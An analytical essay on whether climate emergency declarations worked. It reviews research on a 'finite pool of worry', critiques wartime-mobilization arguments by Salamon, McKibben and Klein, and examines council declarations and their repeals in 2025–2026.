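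The timing of the surveys weakens this result a little. The first closed on 12 April 2019, before the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. Concern could have risen during that year's protests and fallen back in 2020 without the two surveys showing it. Evensen and his co-authors doubt this, partly because views changed no differently among people who had heard about the school strikes or the Australian wildfires than among people who hadn't. Another limitation is that they asked how serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much people worried about it.

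Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 people in Norway from January 2020 to January 2021. Among everyone who answered in each year, average worry about climate change fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The fall was mainly among people born before 1980.

But changes in people's climate worry were unrelated to their worry about infection, whereas that explanation predicts the largest falls among those most afraid of the virus. However, the Norwegians were not very afraid of catching the virus themselves, and the researchers did not ask about jobs or loneliness, either of which could have displaced worry about the climate. The fall didn't last. Gregersen and colleagues cite surveys from later in 2021 in which climate worry reached a record high in several countries, including Norway.

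Elsewhere in Europe, *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, found that climate concern in 28 countries rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight further rise in the pandemic's second year. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. This correlation alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, since some people worry about everything.

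A better test is to see what happens when the same person becomes more worried about the virus. A team that included Weber did this in the United States, Italy and China. An early summary of the results, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reports that when people's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. The full paper, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), concluded that there was "limited evidence" for the hypothesis, which Weber had done much to spread.

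### What it did to attention

The same team found good evidence for a related hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, which holds that more attention to one threat leaves less for others. As COVID-19 took over Twitter and the news, people gave less attention to climate change and terrorism, but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic had made more pressing.

Other researchers counted social media posts about climate change and found large falls. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) gives yearly totals for Twitter.

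| Measure | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of UK tweets with the word "climate" | 0.145% | 0.064% | Evensen and colleagues |
| Share of US Facebook links about climate change | 0.25% | 0.05% | Spisak and colleagues |
| Tweets that mention "climate change" | 8 million (2019) | 5.6 million (2020), 5.3 million (2021) | Stony Brook Medicine |

(The UK figures cover only tweets with a location. The Facebook figures are daily medians, and the pandemic figure covers late March to early August 2020.)

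On Facebook, sharing of content about climate change recovered briefly in the autumn of 2020, when wildfires broke records in the United States, and then dropped again. The recovery was largest in the West, where many of the fires were.

Tweets about climate change also expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*. They accounted for news coverage, natural disasters and political events, and concluded that the pool of worry is finite. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Fear and anxiety again fell when COVID-19 surged, but the link weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

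### Why surveys and posts disagree

A poll question about climate change draws people's attention to it. Twitter users have to think of the subject unprompted, and in 2020 they had much else to think about. If people's attention is limited but their capacity for worry is not, we should therefore expect steady poll answers and fewer posts about climate change.

The loss of fear in the remaining tweets is harder to explain. Perhaps people did feel less afraid from day to day, and a survey question brought the fear back. Or perhaps different people were tweeting. The researchers used software to look for emotional words in each day's tweets, rather than following individual users over time. If frightened members of the public stopped posting while companies and research institutes continued, the average tweet would contain fewer fearful words even if nobody had become less afraid.

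Spisak and colleagues distrust the surveys instead, because people may exaggerate their concern to make a good impression. Some probably do, but they would have exaggerated before the pandemic too, so this would hide a fall in concern only if the exaggeration had increased since then.

I find the surveys more convincing on worry, mainly because some of the researchers surveyed the same people more than once. The posts are better evidence of what people were paying attention to.

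### Wars and prices

A pandemic may displace other worries less than most crises do. Weber has blamed earlier dips in climate concern on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crash of 2008, according to Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*. Evensen and colleagues accept that the 2008 recession displaced climate concern, but suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

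Since 2022 people have had wars and inflation to worry about, and the polls seem to contradict each other. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2025* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of people were concerned about the impacts of climate change in their country, and that concern had risen since 2022 in 18 of 27 countries. In the same year Ipsos ran a survey in 50 countries for the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Sustainability Magazine's *Ipsos* (2025) reports from it that climate concern was "sharply declining":

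| Country | Climate change as a top concern, 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 51% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 35% |
| Germany | 42% | 34% |
| Kenya | 42% | 30% |
| Brazil | 18% | 33% |

Both results can be right, because the second survey ranked worries against one another. War came first with 52 per cent, while climate change had 31 per cent. A Dane may be as worried about the climate as she was in 2022 and still rank war above it.

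The rankings also depend on whether people are thinking about the present or the future. In 2026 climate change came about 11th in Ipsos' regular poll of what worries people, behind crime, inflation and unemployment. Yet Ipsos iSay's *Earth Day 2026* (2026) reports that 75 per cent felt vulnerable to it, and that it still came first among global risks for the next five to ten years. Campaigners use the word "emergency" to present climate change as a current danger, but after ten years of declarations most people still seem to see it as a future one.

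That matters when people have to choose what to pay for. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change Report 2026* (2026) finds that half of people in 31 countries would support governments that put low energy prices first even if emissions rose.

Worry about climate change has fallen in some places. EDF's *Obs'COP 24, what can we learn from this international climate survey* reports that the share of people who were "very concerned" fell from 43 to 40 per cent worldwide between 2022 and 2024, and from 35 to 29 per cent in France. Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* reports that, in GlobeScan's polling, concern fell between 2024 and 2025 in every Asian country surveyed except Japan. GlobeScan's Chris Coulter suggested that the war in Gaza, inequality and the cost of living might have drawn attention away from climate change, but he also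 thought that people were hearing less about it.

Research is mixed on whether war reduces concern about climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites a finding that climate worry decreases during armed conflicts. Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis* describes a 2025 study by Mateusz Błaszczyk and Berenika Dyczek in which Ukrainians became more concerned about climate change after the war began. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that living through one danger can make people more aware of others.

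### Do people tire of alarms?

Crisis fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after long or repeated exposure to them. Unlike crowding out, it could happen even if climate change were the only problem in the world. Concern about climate change should return after a war that crowded it out, but if repeated alarms have reduced it, it should stay low for as long as the alarms continue.

Few studies separate crowding out from fatigue. EDF suggests that its respondents may be getting used to climate change, but they also lived through a war in Europe and high inflation during the same years. Ipsos iSay reports that the share of people who think individuals must act on climate change fell from 72 per cent in 2021 to 61 per cent in 2026. Some people may be tired of being asked to act, and others may have decided that the job belongs to governments.

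If people were tiring of climate change, their news habits might show it. A 2025 survey of eight countries by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford, found that people were using less climate news in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The decline was mostly in television and among people over 45. Interest in the subject remained high and stable in most of the countries, though it had fallen slightly in France and Germany since 2022. The researchers think use fell partly because broadcasters are offering less climate news, so people may be seeing less of it without having lost interest.

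The pandemic may be a clearer case of people tiring of a crisis. Gregersen and colleagues point out that repeated threats can numb people, and that Norwegians had already been through several waves of infection by January 2021. Numbness could also explain why surges of COVID-19 had less effect on climate tweets in 2021 and 2022, since people who had tired of the pandemic may have had more attention for other issues.

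The cry-wolf effect is a stronger objection to deadlines than to the word "emergency". People know within a day whether a forecast storm came, but a council that declares a climate emergency usually makes no prediction that residents can check so quickly.

A council can also lose interest once it has taken one step against a problem, and declaring an emergency could be that step. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk do one thing about it, feel better and stop. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed how they grew their crops, changed how they sold them or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these.

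### Can a climate emergency push other problems aside?

Most of this research is about whether another crisis crowds out climate change. Critics of emergency declarations claim the reverse, that climate change crowds out other problems, and far fewer researchers have tested that.

Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, used polls from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 to test whether concern for the environment crowds out other concerns, and whether they crowd it out. She adapted a model that ecologists use for predators and prey, treating each concern as a population whose growth depends on the size of the others. When concern about the economy rose, concern about the environment often fell. But when concern about the environment rose, concern about the economy often rose as well. She proposes a "pyramid of worries", with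 the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where almost every other worry can reduce it. These patterns in polls can't prove what caused what, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if, as the critics claim, concern about the environment crowded out other worries. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiment on AI tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, and also found no such effect.

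There is therefore little evidence that worry about climate change crowds out other worries. The argument that it crowds out attention is stronger, because a front page or a council meeting has room for only so many subjects. But climate change has never taken up much of the public's attention. In the year from March 2019, during which Parliament declared an emergency and Extinction Rebellion blocked the streets of London, about one in 700 British tweets contained the word "climate". Even if every one of them displaced a tweet about something else, the other subjects lost very little. Climate change can displace more of a council's work, because a council has far fewer hours and staff than the public has, and an officer who spends the week on a climate plan can't spend it on housing.

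## Is wartime mobilization a good model for climate action?

Some campaigners want climate change to take priority over other business and call for wartime mobilization, in which the state redirects the economy on the scale seen in the Second World War. The idea is older than the emergency declarations. According to *Climate Change Is Not World War* (2019), Al Gore, Senator Lamar Alexander and the environmentalist Lester Brown had been calling for a national "mobilization" for more than a decade. In 2011 environmental groups demanded one from the presidents of the United States and China.

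### Emergency mode

Margaret Klein Salamon, a clinical psychologist, developed a theory behind the idea in *Leading the Public into Emergency Mode*, first published in 2016. She contrasts two ways in which a person or a country can function. In normal mode, people balance many priorities and save some of their resources for later. In emergency mode, they make solving the crisis their top priority, devote huge resources to it, and take pride in doing their part. Someone whose house is on fire is in emergency mode for minutes, but a cancer patient or a country at war can stay in it for years, as long as people also find time to rest and see their families.

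Salamon thinks people enter emergency mode only if they feel able to cope, and that otherwise they may panic or despair. An attack like the one on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 can put a whole country into emergency mode at once. Climate change can't do that, because nobody intends it and it unfolds over decades. Salamon therefore wants activists to enter emergency mode first and let others see it.

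Salamon defines emergency mode as the state in which people respond "optimally" to a crisis, so emergency mode works by definition. If a country devoted itself entirely to one problem and handled it badly, she could say it had panicked rather than entered emergency mode. To judge mobilization as a model, readers need to know how often countries that give one problem top priority handle it well, but Salamon mostly describes successes.

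Salamon's main peacetime example is ACT UP, the AIDS activists who blockaded offices of the US drug regulator and interrupted a live television news broadcast. They won more money for research and gave patients a say in how companies develop drugs. But Salamon accepts that they were a determined minority who pressured particular agencies and companies, and that they never put the whole public into emergency mode. She argues that responding to climate change needs much wider agreement because the whole economy has to change. If so, ACT UP's success is evidence that well-aimed protest can work, but it is little evidence about national mobilization.

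### The smoke-filled room

Salamon also claims that both modes are contagious. She quotes the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who in 1968 asked people to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room and then let smoke in through a vent. According to a Macmillan textbook, 75 per cent of the people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

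Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real participants. *Bystander Apathy*, a post that circulates among people who worry about AI risk, explains that anyone reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of these groups. If each person had been as likely to act as someone alone, at least one of the three would have reported it in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent

of the groups. People evidently looked at one another, saw no alarm and decided that nothing was wrong.

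Climate campaigners sometimes exaggerate Latané and Darley's experiment. A column in the National Observer (2023) says that nine in ten people would keep filling in the form for "as long as 20 minutes", but the researchers ended the test after six minutes. The column uses the experiment to defend disruptive protest, on the grounds that someone has to pull the fire alarm.

Latané and Darley's experiment put calm actors in the room but never alarmed ones, so it showed that calm spreads but didn't test whether alarm does too. In the 63-country tournament, telling people how many of their compatriots saw climate change as a global emergency had no effect. Seeing other people act may be more persuasive than reading a percentage, but Salamon's theory needs evidence of that.

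Later research supports the bystander effect, but the effect seems to be weaker when the danger is obvious. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also cites a study of security camera footage from three countries, which found that bystanders stepped in during nine out of ten incidents. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports more cautiously that the effect is "less pronounced" when people see a situation as dangerous. These findings could give Salamon some support, since they suggest that people act once they are sure the danger is real.

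People also help more readily when they share an identity with the person in need. In an experiment that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, Manchester United supporters were more likely to help a fallen jogger in a United shirt than one in a Liverpool shirt. The difference disappeared when researchers first got them to think of themselves as football fans in general. A war gives most of a country a shared identity, whereas climate change divides Americans by party.

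There is better evidence for disruptive protest than the smoke experiment. The National Observer column cites a survey by the Social Change Lab, a research group, in which almost 70 per cent of academics who study social movements called disruptive tactics effective, though 78 per cent of the British public thought they hindered a cause. The sociologist Dana Fisher says that people who have experienced such protests usually keep their views on climate change or become more worried.

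### What the United States did in the war

Bill McKibben, founder of the campaign group 350.org, made the best-known case for mobilization in *A World at War* (2016). He argues that climate change is literally a war, because it is already taking territory and lives. He draws most of his lessons from American industry, which he thinks won World War II by building big factories very fast.

American military spending rose from under 2 per cent of GDP in 1940 to more than a third by 1943. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, and the car companies switched to weapons. Cadillac made over 10,000 light tanks, and Oldsmobile made cannons. Much of the money for new plants came from the government. McKibben cites the historian Mark Wilson, who found that one federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, spent $9 billion on 2,300 projects and leased the factories to private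 firms.

| Measure | Wartime figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top rate of income tax | 88% in 1942, 94% in 1944 | Salamon |
| Tax on excess profits | about 25% of government revenue | Salamon |
| Synthetic share of US rubber production | from under 1% to about 70% in four years | Salamon |
| People who moved for a war job | over 10% of the population | Salamon |
| Vegetables grown in home gardens | over 40% | Salamon |

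Households also lent the government their savings by buying war bonds. The government rationed petrol, tyres, meat, butter, sugar and shoes, controlled wages and prices, and set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. The United States fought for less than four years, though it had begun rearming earlier. McKibben points out that the ships and planes that won the Battle of Midway in 1942 were built before Pearl Harbor.

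Both writers exaggerate an already impressive record. Salamon says that President Roosevelt wanted 60,000 planes in two years and got more than three times as many by 1944. Roosevelt actually asked Congress in January 1942 for 60,000 that year and 125,000 the next, and the factories built about 48,000 and 86,000. McKibben writes that Ford's huge plant near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was producing a bomber every hour within months of being built in 1941, but it didn't reach that rate until 1944. These were still extraordinary achievements, but even a government that could commandeer factories missed its targets and needed about three years to get its most famous plant to produce a bomber an hour.

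### From the war to the climate

In *A Good War* (2020), the Canadian writer Seth Klein argued for wartime mobilization as a model for Canada's climate action. He told The Breach that Canada had no New Deal in the 1930s and that the war served the same purpose, with the government spending what it had to, creating new institutions and reaching full employment. In Policy Options, he proposed four markers of a government that has understood an emergency. He later listed six in *It’s a f&%#ing climate emergency! Why aren’t we acting like it?* (2025), a podcast episode from Break In Case of Emergency: the government spends what it takes to win, creates new institutions, replaces voluntary measures with mandatory ones, tells the truth about the danger, leaves no one behind, and treats Indigenous rights and leadership as essential. These markers are more useful than the wartime comparison behind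 them, because voters can check a government against most of them without agreeing that the country is at war.

Whether the world needs wartime speed depends on the target. Albert cites an estimate by the anthropologist Jason Hickel that keeping to 1.5°C would take emissions cuts of 5 to 7 per cent every year until 2050, and 10 to 15 per cent in rich countries. Some plans would therefore bring back rationing, with a hard cap on emissions and energy use and a fair share for each person. But the 1.5°C target is out of reach, and cutting about 3.3 per cent of today's emissions each year for 30 years would be enough for 2°C. That is still far faster than the world has ever cut emissions, but it is a weaker argument for a war economy.

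The shift to clean energy would also take a much smaller share of economic output than the war did. In 2021 the International Energy Agency estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require annual clean energy investment of about $4 trillion by 2030. That is under 4 per cent of what the world economy now produces, or about a tenth of the share the United States spent on the war.

Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf (2013) examined the war economies as a model for rapid emissions cuts and found useful lessons about speed and finance, but also serious problems for democratic control. McKibben's account illustrates both. The government paid for factories that private investors would not have risked building, but it also cancelled contracts abruptly, put whole workforces out of work and seized firms that refused its orders. Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool (2017) object to the war metaphor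 itself. Albert lists them among the critics who fear that a rush to cut emissions would mean neglecting past and present injustice.

### Who is the enemy?

McKibben concedes that carbon and methane are "neither sentient nor evil". When the Democracy Now! presenter Juan González challenged the comparison to war, McKibben replied that people are "under siege" rather than going to war. A writer for HuffPost objected that the climate isn't attacking anyone, and that treating nature as an enemy is the attitude that caused the problem.

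Aronoff, in *In the War Against Climate Change, Physics Isn't the Enemy*, agrees that there is a fight but says the opponents are corporations and the far right. That description fits the politics of climate change better, but it weakens the comparison with 1941, because Pearl Harbor united Americans against foreigners and the opponents Aronoff describes include American employers and voters. Roosevelt could also win over reluctant industrialists with large orders for weapons. In a climate mobilization, the government would place orders with carmakers and steelworks, but it would ask coal and oil companies to shut down, and McKibben puts the world's investment in fossil fuel infrastructure at $20 trillion.

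Governments can take drastic action without an enemy, however. In 2020 they closed businesses and paid people to stay at home because of a virus, which, like carbon dioxide, has no intentions. But the virus could kill voters within weeks, and most people expected the restrictions to be short.

### When would it end?

People put up with rationing and high taxes in wartime partly because they expect the war to end. Even after it ends, governments can find controls hard to lift. Britain began to ration food in January 1940 and stopped only in July 1954, nine years after the war. A 30-year decline in emissions would last more than twice as long as British rationing. McKibben himself notes that American solidarity quickly gave way after 1945 to the largest boom in personal consumption the world had seen. If a climate mobilization ended the same way while cars and power stations still burned fossil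 fuels, emissions would rise again.

Advocates can reasonably reply that, at least for energy, the hardest effort could be fairly short, because people don't need to keep making sacrifices once the wind farms and power lines are built.

### Bombers and solar panels

In wartime, factories made things for an army to use up, and the government bought nearly all of them at almost any price. A climate mobilization would mostly build things that last. Solar panels have to work for decades, and heat pumps have to suit millions of householders who can refuse to buy them, so a government can't simply order the result it wants, as it could with tanks.

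Construction is an advantage in other ways. McKibben cites estimates that a worldwide switch to renewable energy would prevent 4 to 7 million deaths from air pollution a year and add about two million jobs in the United States. A solar panel is also far simpler than a bomber with over 1.2 million parts.

### Would people agree to it?

Critics to McKibben's right thought his biggest problem was getting the public's consent. The Breakthrough Institute's *A Climate Movement at War* calls his enthusiasm for seizing firms and cancelling contracts "the conservative's worst nightmare", and complains that he asks for hardly any sacrifices his own supporters would dislike. *Red, Race and Blue* (2016) asks whether Americans would trust their government to run a mobilization at all.

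McKibben told Grid, a Philadelphia magazine, that movements exist to create political will. He could add that the US Chamber of Commerce opposed involvement in the war before businesses came to support it. But an attack, rather than a movement, changed Americans' minds. Half of the people Ipsos polled in 2026 said they would accept higher emissions to keep energy cheap. A government that imposed wartime controls on such voters might lose the next election, and its successor could abolish the controls long before emissions reached zero.

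### The solar boom

McKibben's most concrete proposal was to build factories. Tom Solomon, a retired engineer, calculated for him that the United States needed 295 solar factories, each making one gigawatt of panels a year, and a similar effort for wind turbines. Solomon called the pace "the upper end of what I could possibly imagine".

By 2024 China had more than twice that much capacity to make solar panels, and it had not put its economy on a war footing. Germany had created demand from 2000 by guaranteeing solar producers a high price for their electricity. Chinese companies then expanded with the help of state loans and local subsidies, and competed so fiercely that many lost money. The price of panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Similarly, subsidies for buyers, emissions rules for carmakers and cheaper batteries helped electric cars rise from 2.6 per cent of new car sales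 in 2019 to more than 20 per cent in 2024.

This history supports the Canadian journalist Markham Hislop, who argued against Klein in Energi Media's *Klein vs Hislop* that cheap clean technology and supportive policy would work faster than command and control. Klein was right that governments had to spend heavily and early, since solar power is unlikely to have become so cheap without that spending. But they spent through industrial policy, which let companies compete and customers decide whether to buy.

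Industrial policy has been much less successful at getting rid of the old technology. Much of the new solar power has supplemented fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Klein's call for mandatory measures is strongest here, since Roosevelt's government ordered a stop to car production instead of leaving it to the market. But such measures don't require a war economy. A carbon price and ordinary pollution rules helped Britain phase out coal power, and its last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, almost nine years after a Conservative government announced the phase-out.

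## What did the climate emergency declarations achieve?

Most climate emergency declarations came from local councils, which can't set a carbon price or close a power station. A council can promise to cut emissions, write a plan and report on its progress, and most British councils that declared an emergency promised at least to write one. It is much less clear whether the declarations reduced emissions, and few researchers have tried to find out.

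### What councils promised

In a typical British declaration, the authority sets a target year, usually 2030, tells officials to write a climate action plan, and asks the national government for help. *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?* (Harvey-Scholes, 2019) counted the promises in 237 declarations by UK authorities, from parish councils to devolved governments. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) coded 300 local declarations from 24 countries and found far fewer firm promises.

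| Promise | 237 UK declarations | 300 declarations in 24 countries |
|---|---|---|
| A target of the council's own | 67% | 9% |
| A plan | 89% | 19% |

(The UK figure for plans includes reports on what the declaration would mean in practice.)

Some of this difference probably comes from the method. Ruiz-Campillo and her co-authors worked from a campaigners' archive that sometimes recorded only that a declaration existed. In those cases they had to rely on minutes, interviews and press articles, which may have left out the plan.

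Hardly any of the 300 declarations involved money. In ten, governments set some aside or asked another level of government for it, and in seven, they promised to stop investing in fossil fuels.

The declarations also have little legal force. *Local authorities and climate action*, by IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, points out that UK councils have no clear legal duty to tackle climate change. In 2021, Islington council in London asked the High Court to help it recover a building site from protesters who wanted to save the trees there. The protesters argued that building the new homes was inconsistent with the council's declaration. The court was unenthusiastic about this argument, according to Francis Taylor Building's *The Potential Legal Effect of Declarations of Climate Emergency*.

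A bigger obstacle is that councils produce very little of the emissions in their areas. Harvey-Scholes found that the buildings, vehicles and services of 114 authorities generally accounted for less than 5 per cent of local emissions. The rest comes from homes, businesses and traffic. Councils can influence these through planning decisions and bus services, but national governments control the main roads and limit how strict local planning policies can be.

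A council that promises a net-zero borough by 2030 is therefore mostly promising what other people will do. Many councils knew this, and 57 per cent of the British declarations came with a request to the government, mainly for more powers and money.

### What happened after the vote

In London, 28 of the 32 borough councils declared an emergency within about a year. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about how this had happened and what it was for. Many called the declarations statements of intent, and several called them political gestures. One policymaker said the intentions "just simply can't be delivered" without powers and money from central government. A campaigner described "a bit of a copycat thing" between neighbouring boroughs and doubted much thought had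 gone into the dates.

Another interviewee thought nearly every borough was doing more than before, and some "vastly more". These are the opinions of people close to the subject. Howarth and her co-authors did not measure spending or emissions.

Howarth and her co-authors found that only three of the 28 declarations mentioned adaptation, such as preparing for floods. When a borough cuts its emissions, the benefit is spread over the whole world and its own residents get almost none of it, whereas a flood barrier protects the people who paid for it. Councils also have more control over adaptation. The researchers argue that councils could gain more by concentrating on it, though a declaration that began with street protests about emissions was never likely to focus on adaptation.

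Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that the charity's review also found many councils whose action did not match their words, alongside many examples of good work. Many councils had a target but no milestones or monitoring. Without these, residents can't tell whether their council is on course until the target year arrives.

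More favourable accounts tend to start with the successes. *This is Not a Drill* (Plastrik, 2021), written for the National League of Cities, points to American communities, among the nearly 140 local governments that had declared an emergency, that used their declarations to start cutting carbon. Such examples show that a declaration can lead to action, but not how often it does. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words* calls a 2025 study of councils' climate planning "a vindication for campaigners", but leaves the question "Are emissions actually dropping?" to future research.

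Ruiz-Campillo and her co-authors concluded that most cities had not adopted plans that went much further than their existing ones. The researchers assessed the declarations' contents within a year or two of most being issued, so their conclusion can't rule out later effects.

### Why it is hard to find an effect

Comparing councils that declared an emergency with those that did not can't by itself show what the declarations achieved. Councils chose whether to declare, and those that did were different to begin with. In London, all 24 boroughs run by Labour or the Liberal Democrats declared an emergency, compared with four of the eight run by Conservatives. If emissions later fell faster in the declaring boroughs, the cause could be the declaration, the party in charge, or the kind of voters who elected that party.

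Some councils also acted without declaring an emergency. Bromley, one of the four London boroughs that made no declaration, took the view that there was an emergency whether or not it declared one. It set a net-zero target of 2029, a year earlier than most neighbouring boroughs that had declared an emergency.

The reasons councils gave for declaring an emergency make it harder to credit the declarations with any later emissions cuts. Of the 300 declarations that Ruiz-Campillo and her co-authors read, 71 cited the council's history of environmental commitment and 65 cited pressure from residents and environmental groups, while only 28 mentioned climate damage the area had already suffered. A council with a long environmental record and insistent residents would probably have cut emissions without declaring an emergency.

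Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that British councils with more ambitious climate targets and plans have also been more effective at reducing emissions. This comparison can mislead because the emissions data stop in 2019, the year the first large wave of councils declared climate emergencies, and few of them could have carried out a new plan by then. The ambitious councils may have been the ones where emissions were already falling.

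By 2021 about three-quarters of UK councils had declared a climate emergency, which left few councils without a declaration to compare them with. *Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* points out that there has been little research even on the broader question of whether cities' climate efforts of any kind reduce emissions.

Economists can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose electric cars rose from 5 to 20 per cent of new registrations in districts that declared an emergency, and from 3 to 18 per cent in the others. The declaring districts were ahead throughout, but both groups gained 15 percentage points, so the declarations apparently made no difference. Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, applied this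 method to car registrations in German districts from 2015 to 2023 and found no significant difference between districts with and without declarations.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, though it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without any declarations. Changing which cars residents buy is also a lot to expect of a declaration, which commits the council to act. Someone choosing a car probably cares more about its price and where to charge it than about what the council has declared. The result gives no reason to think that declarations change what residents buy, but it doesn't show whether councils changed their own actions.

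A stronger test would compare councils where a motion narrowly passed with councils where one narrowly failed, since these should be alike in most other ways. Researchers would also need a measure of what the councils did next, such as the scorecard of English councils' climate plans that *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks* uses to study the influence of political parties.

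### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

The councils that have repealed their declarations since 2025 are a tiny share of the jurisdictions on the campaigners' list, and most of the English councils that did so had recently come under Reform UK control.

Durham's council rescinded its climate emergency declaration in July 2025, two months after Reform won the county, and declared a "care emergency" over children's services instead. The new majority evidently didn't object to the word "emergency" itself. Barber reports that Kent and Derbyshire, also run by Reform, have scrapped their climate declarations too.

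What happened to the policies varied from place to place.

| Council | Declared | Repeal of the word | Targets and policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | 2021 | failed in 2025, passed 10–5 in 2026 | many remain in place |
| Newcastle-under-Lyme | 2019 | passed in July 2026 | 2030 target dropped, electric bin lorries cancelled a month earlier |
| North Northamptonshire | 2021 | motion in September 2026 | target moved from 2030 to 2050 a year earlier |
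| Sandwell | 2020 | motion in October 2026 | officers would review them, keeping "proportionate" carbon cuts |

Calgary has repealed its climate emergency declaration, but many of its climate spending commitments are still in the budget. Western Standard, a right-leaning Canadian news site, reports that critics of the declaration cited more than $214 million in such spending across city departments, much of it on electric buses. The councillors behind the repeal said they would next find out how much the city had spent in the name of the emergency and whether the spending had achieved anything.

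In Calgary, a former councillor called the declaration "a political stunt", while other critics blamed it for enabling expensive programmes. These complaints are hard to reconcile. Repealing the declaration can save money only if it led to the spending, in which case it achieved more than most researchers have been able to show.

Newcastle-under-Lyme council, in the English Midlands, had already cancelled its plan for electric bin lorries when it announced that it would seek to withdraw its climate emergency declaration (Lepone, 2026, *Council to ditch net zero agenda in bid to save £2m*). It expected to save £70,000 per lorry, another £2.19 million by buying conventional lorries that meet the latest emissions standards, and £349,000 in financing costs. Lepone's follow-up, *Council calls off climate emergency declaration* (2026), puts the total savings claimed from scrapping the net-zero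 plans at £6.2 million. The savings the council itemized in June all came from the lorries, and it could have made them without withdrawing the declaration.

In North Northamptonshire, Ben Williams of the Green group complained that the council would stop measuring carbon as well as drop its climate emergency declaration. If he is right, ending the measurements matters more, because without them nobody can check whether the council is on course for its 2050 target.

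In Sandwell, near Birmingham, the previous Labour administration had aimed to make the council carbon neutral by 2030 and the borough by 2041. The motion from the deputy leader, Gary Dale, did not mention climate change or net zero. According to Black Country Radio's *Reform to axe climate emergency declaration*, it reaffirmed the council's commitment to energy efficiency and to carbon cuts that "delivered clear benefits", but gave priority to housing, jobs and regeneration.

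Barber's article appeared hours before the North Northamptonshire vote, and Black Country Radio's appeared a week before the Sandwell vote, so neither gives the result. Barber expected the North Northamptonshire motion to pass because Reform had a majority of 12.

The number of repeals probably understates how many councils have given up on their promises, because repeals make the news, while a council that keeps its declaration but misses its target may go unnoticed.

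### Did the word make the policies easier to attack?

A declaration gives opponents something to vote against. They can repeal it in an evening, whereas removing a council's climate policies one by one is slow because the policies are scattered across budgets, transport strategies and planning documents. In Sandwell, the motion would also require officers to review every strategy, plan and policy linked to the declaration, so the declaration would help them find what to change.

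Opponents also attacked the word "emergency" itself. Andre Chabot, one of the two councillors who led the repeal in Calgary, called it misleading and alarmist, and Leon Gibbs mocked the idea of an emergency with a target 24 years away. One interviewee told Howarth and her co-authors that some Conservative councils had thought the word "a bit hyperbolic" from the start, although they saw that they needed to act on climate change. A milder motion might have won those councils over and given later opponents less to ridicule.

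The order of events suggests that the policies would have been at risk with or without a declaration. North Northamptonshire postponed its target, and Newcastle-under-Lyme cancelled its lorries, while both declarations were still in force. The leader of Newcastle-under-Lyme council, Jonathan Gullis, mostly talked about money for bins, clean streets and safety, and his complaint about "Net Zero virtue signalling" would apply equally to a council that had set a target without declaring an emergency. In Calgary, a repeal motion lost by 10 votes to 4 in 2025, and a similar motion to repeal the same declaration passed by 10 to 5 after the council's membership changed.

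Researchers could check this by looking at Reform-controlled councils that never declared an emergency. If those councils cut their climate policies just as deeply, the word "emergency" made little difference.

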